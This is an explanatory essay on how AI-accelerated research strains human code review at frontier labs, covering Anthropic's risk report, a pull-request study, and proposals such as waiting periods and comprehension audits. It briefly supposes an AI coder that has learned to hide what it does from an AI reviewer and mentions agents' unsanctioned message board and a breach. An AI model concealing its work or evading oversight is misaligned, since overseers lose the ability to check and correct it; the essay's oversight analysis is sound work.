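Anthropic's redactions make all this hard to verify. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but he defended the redactions, arguing that explaining what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

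The review also found that Anthropic had been more certain in public than in private. In its public risk report in August, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

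METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, later wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. When estimates are this uncertain, a company can honestly conclude that it is on either side of a threshold, and Anthropic was judging its own position.

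### Whether engineers understand what they approve

Some of the people doing this research say they are losing track of it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who has days when everything breaks "and I don't understand why". Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more, and that he and his colleagues are becoming less able and less willing to take "true ownership" of work that models drive. A few remarks can't establish how common this is, but these are more credible because both people had good reason to want to seem in command of their work.

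Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, has said that at the company's next stage, Claude would start most of the agents itself. People would oversee hundreds or thousands of them "by exception", looking closely only when something seemed wrong. An engineer in that position would never see most of the work, and so would have no chance to refuse it.

When no person has read the code that an AI system wrote, people can question only the system about it. An optimist can reply that nobody ever understood everything. Programmers rarely read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs, and chief executives don't read the programmers' code. They rely on tests and on people they trust. This is a good reply about routine work, but a compiler follows fixed rules that many people have tested, and a chief executive can question the programmer.

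Some experimental evidence suggests that using AI weakens the skills a reviewer needs. Shen and Tamkin (2026), cited by Bodkin and colleagues, ran randomised experiments with developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it didn't save them a significant amount of time. Senior researchers checking code in a field they know well would probably do better, at least until the field changes.

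Older experiments studied automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it. Mosier and colleagues found in 1996 that people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and deferred less. This supports naming one person who must answer for each approval, although accountability doesn't give reviewers more time to check.

Governments already relied on human reviewers in other fields. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable while shifting blame to the staff who use them. He proposed requiring agencies to provide evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely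 on it. No AI company has to meet that standard for the engineers who approve code written by its models.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed.

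The number of pull requests per active developer rose from about 21 a month to 44. The more cautious estimate is that AI accounted for a 1.5-fold increase, with company-wide trends making up the rest. Total volume grew 3.1 times, partly because there were more developers, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review, and the company increasingly used AI to do it:

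| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests also grew, these percentages understate the change. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (from 11% of the old total to 32% of one 3.1 times as large). People left written comments on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the total grew faster.

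Some of the results support the optimists. Developers didn't undo merged changes more often, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. People also still checked AI's work. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than similar changes by the same developer, and took about 20% longer between the first human review and merging.

He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures can miss defects. A security hole that nobody finds for a year wouldn't appear in their data. They studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and sold business software rather than building frontier models. Still, Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in leading open-source AI projects, where the amount of code grew and human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line.

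### What happens when output doubles

Suppose a company's reviewers have 100 hours a week and receive 200 changes, so they can spend 30 minutes on each. Ten of the changes contain a serious flaw, and a 30-minute review catches 80% of such flaws. Now AI doubles the output to 400 changes, 20 of them flawed, while the reviewers still have 100 hours. They can spend 15 minutes on every change or 30 minutes on half of them. If a 15-minute review catches 60% of flaws, the results are:

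| What the reviewers do | Flaws caught | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|
| Before: check all 200 changes for 30 minutes | 8 of 10 | 2 |
| Check all 400 for 15 minutes | 12 of 20 | 8 |
| Check a random half for 30 minutes | 8 of 20 | 12 |
| Check the half that an AI reviewer picks, which contains all 20 flaws | 16 of 20 | 4 |
| Check the half that an AI reviewer picks, which contains only 5 flaws | 4 of 20 | 16 |

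Doubling the output multiplies the number of missed flaws by four or six if people have no help. An AI reviewer that perfectly picks what people should check greatly reduces that number, but the company still misses twice as many flaws as before, because there are twice as many flaws and people still overlook a fifth of those they check. To get back to two missed flaws, the AI reviewer would also have to fix half of the flaws before anyone saw them.

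The result in the last row is worse than picking at random. This could happen if the AI reviewer has the same blind spots as the AI system that wrote the code, which is a real possibility when both are the same model, or if that system had learned to hide what it was doing. Using a different model as the reviewer would help with shared blind spots. The company could also have its human reviewers check a random sample of the changes that the AI had passed, since otherwise it might never learn which row of the table described its situation.

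AI reviewers also make work for people, who have to decide whether each comment is right. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) used a survey and interviews to examine whether developers who used AI for review had less trouble with the volume. Its results don't support the idea that AI review removes the problem. The results are correlations, which can't establish cause, and the interviews suggested that teams turn to AI review because they are already overloaded.

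The simplest solution is to merge only as much code as people can check. Anthropic has predicted that if its staff can't keep up with Claude, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". That bottleneck would reassure people worried about loss of control, because humans would still set the pace, but a company in a race has an obvious reason to remove it. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could begin this way, with engineers who keep the right to approve changes but no longer have time to read them.

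### Publishing how long checking takes

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how long each new generation of frontier model takes to build and how long it takes to check. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose contents the team has fixed in advance. The team would report what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

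Suppose one model takes six months to build and two to check, and its successor takes three months to build and three to check. Anyone comparing the two would see that building was speeding up while checking was slowing down. The point where the two times become equal has no special significance, and Rosenbacke and colleagues don't treat it as a safety limit. Each company would also publish a rule stating what it must finish checking before it takes the next major step, so that falling behind on checks would delay that step.

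Investors and regulators who can't see the code could use the numbers to spot a growing backlog. They couldn't use them to judge whether the checking was any good, since a team can finish on time without having understood the model. A company could also make itself look better by starting the building clock late or narrowing the review, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor to keep both clocks. The numbers could also miss models that a company never intends to release, because those models may never reach the point at which the building clock stops. The OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was not intended for release.

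### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

Anthropic announced a different remedy on 30 November, along with its delay in pretraining. According to Freedom Bunker, the company must now wait 14 days before using a newly trained model that advances the frontier to help with research on future models, though it can use the model for safety research immediately. Amodei wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. He suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

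The wait limits how often AI can improve itself in a year. If each model needs its predecessor's help, a company that waits 14 days can complete at most 26 rounds of improvement a year, even if building a model takes no time. A 60-day wait would allow six rounds and a 90-day wait four. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It matters most if AI becomes able to build its own successor very quickly, which he says it can't do yet but may soon.

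The 14-day wait would have slowed Anthropic's recent pace only modestly. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October, roughly one every month or two. After a two-week wait, each could still have been used for research for several weeks before the next was ready. Under a 90-day wait, a model finished in mid-July couldn't have been used until mid-October, when at least one newer model would have been in its own waiting period.

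A two-week wait might be enough to catch a flaw that shows up in ordinary testing, but it would probably be too short for the kind of problem OpenAI had in 2026, when almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the agents' message board and the decision to stop the test. A 60-day wait would have covered that period with only a few days to spare.

The wait doesn't limit how big each improvement is, and older models can keep speeding up research in the meantime. The exemption for safety work is sensible, since people want the best tools for that, but it also lets a model that nobody has finished studying work on the safeguards meant to contain it. The wait gives people time to check the model, but unless they must answer a list of questions first, the model can start work on the fifteenth day even if nobody has looked at it.

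Anthropic's staff seem to have used the extra time well. During the delay in pretraining, they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model. But its 14-day rule binds only Anthropic, which can change it at will. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said his company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", and Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

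### Asking engineers to explain their work

Having time to check work doesn't guarantee that anyone understands it, so Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits. Independent auditors would choose an important piece of research and question the engineers responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis, in a meeting that might last 90 minutes. The engineers could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions, and they would have to show that they had understood the work when they approved it. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on that work until they had fixed the problem.

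Auditors could examine a random sample of projects instead of all of them. If the responsible people failed to understand a quarter of a company's projects, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75<sup>17</sup>). If they failed to understand only 5%, auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. Random audits would be good at detecting a general loss of understanding but poor at finding one dangerous change among thousands.

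This would come closer to what Green asked for, because the company would have to produce evidence that its reviewers can do their job. It would still rely on managers to enforce a pause when a team failed. The audits also wouldn't require engineers to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can yet do that reliably. An engineer could pass by explaining every line of the training code without knowing what the finished model would do.
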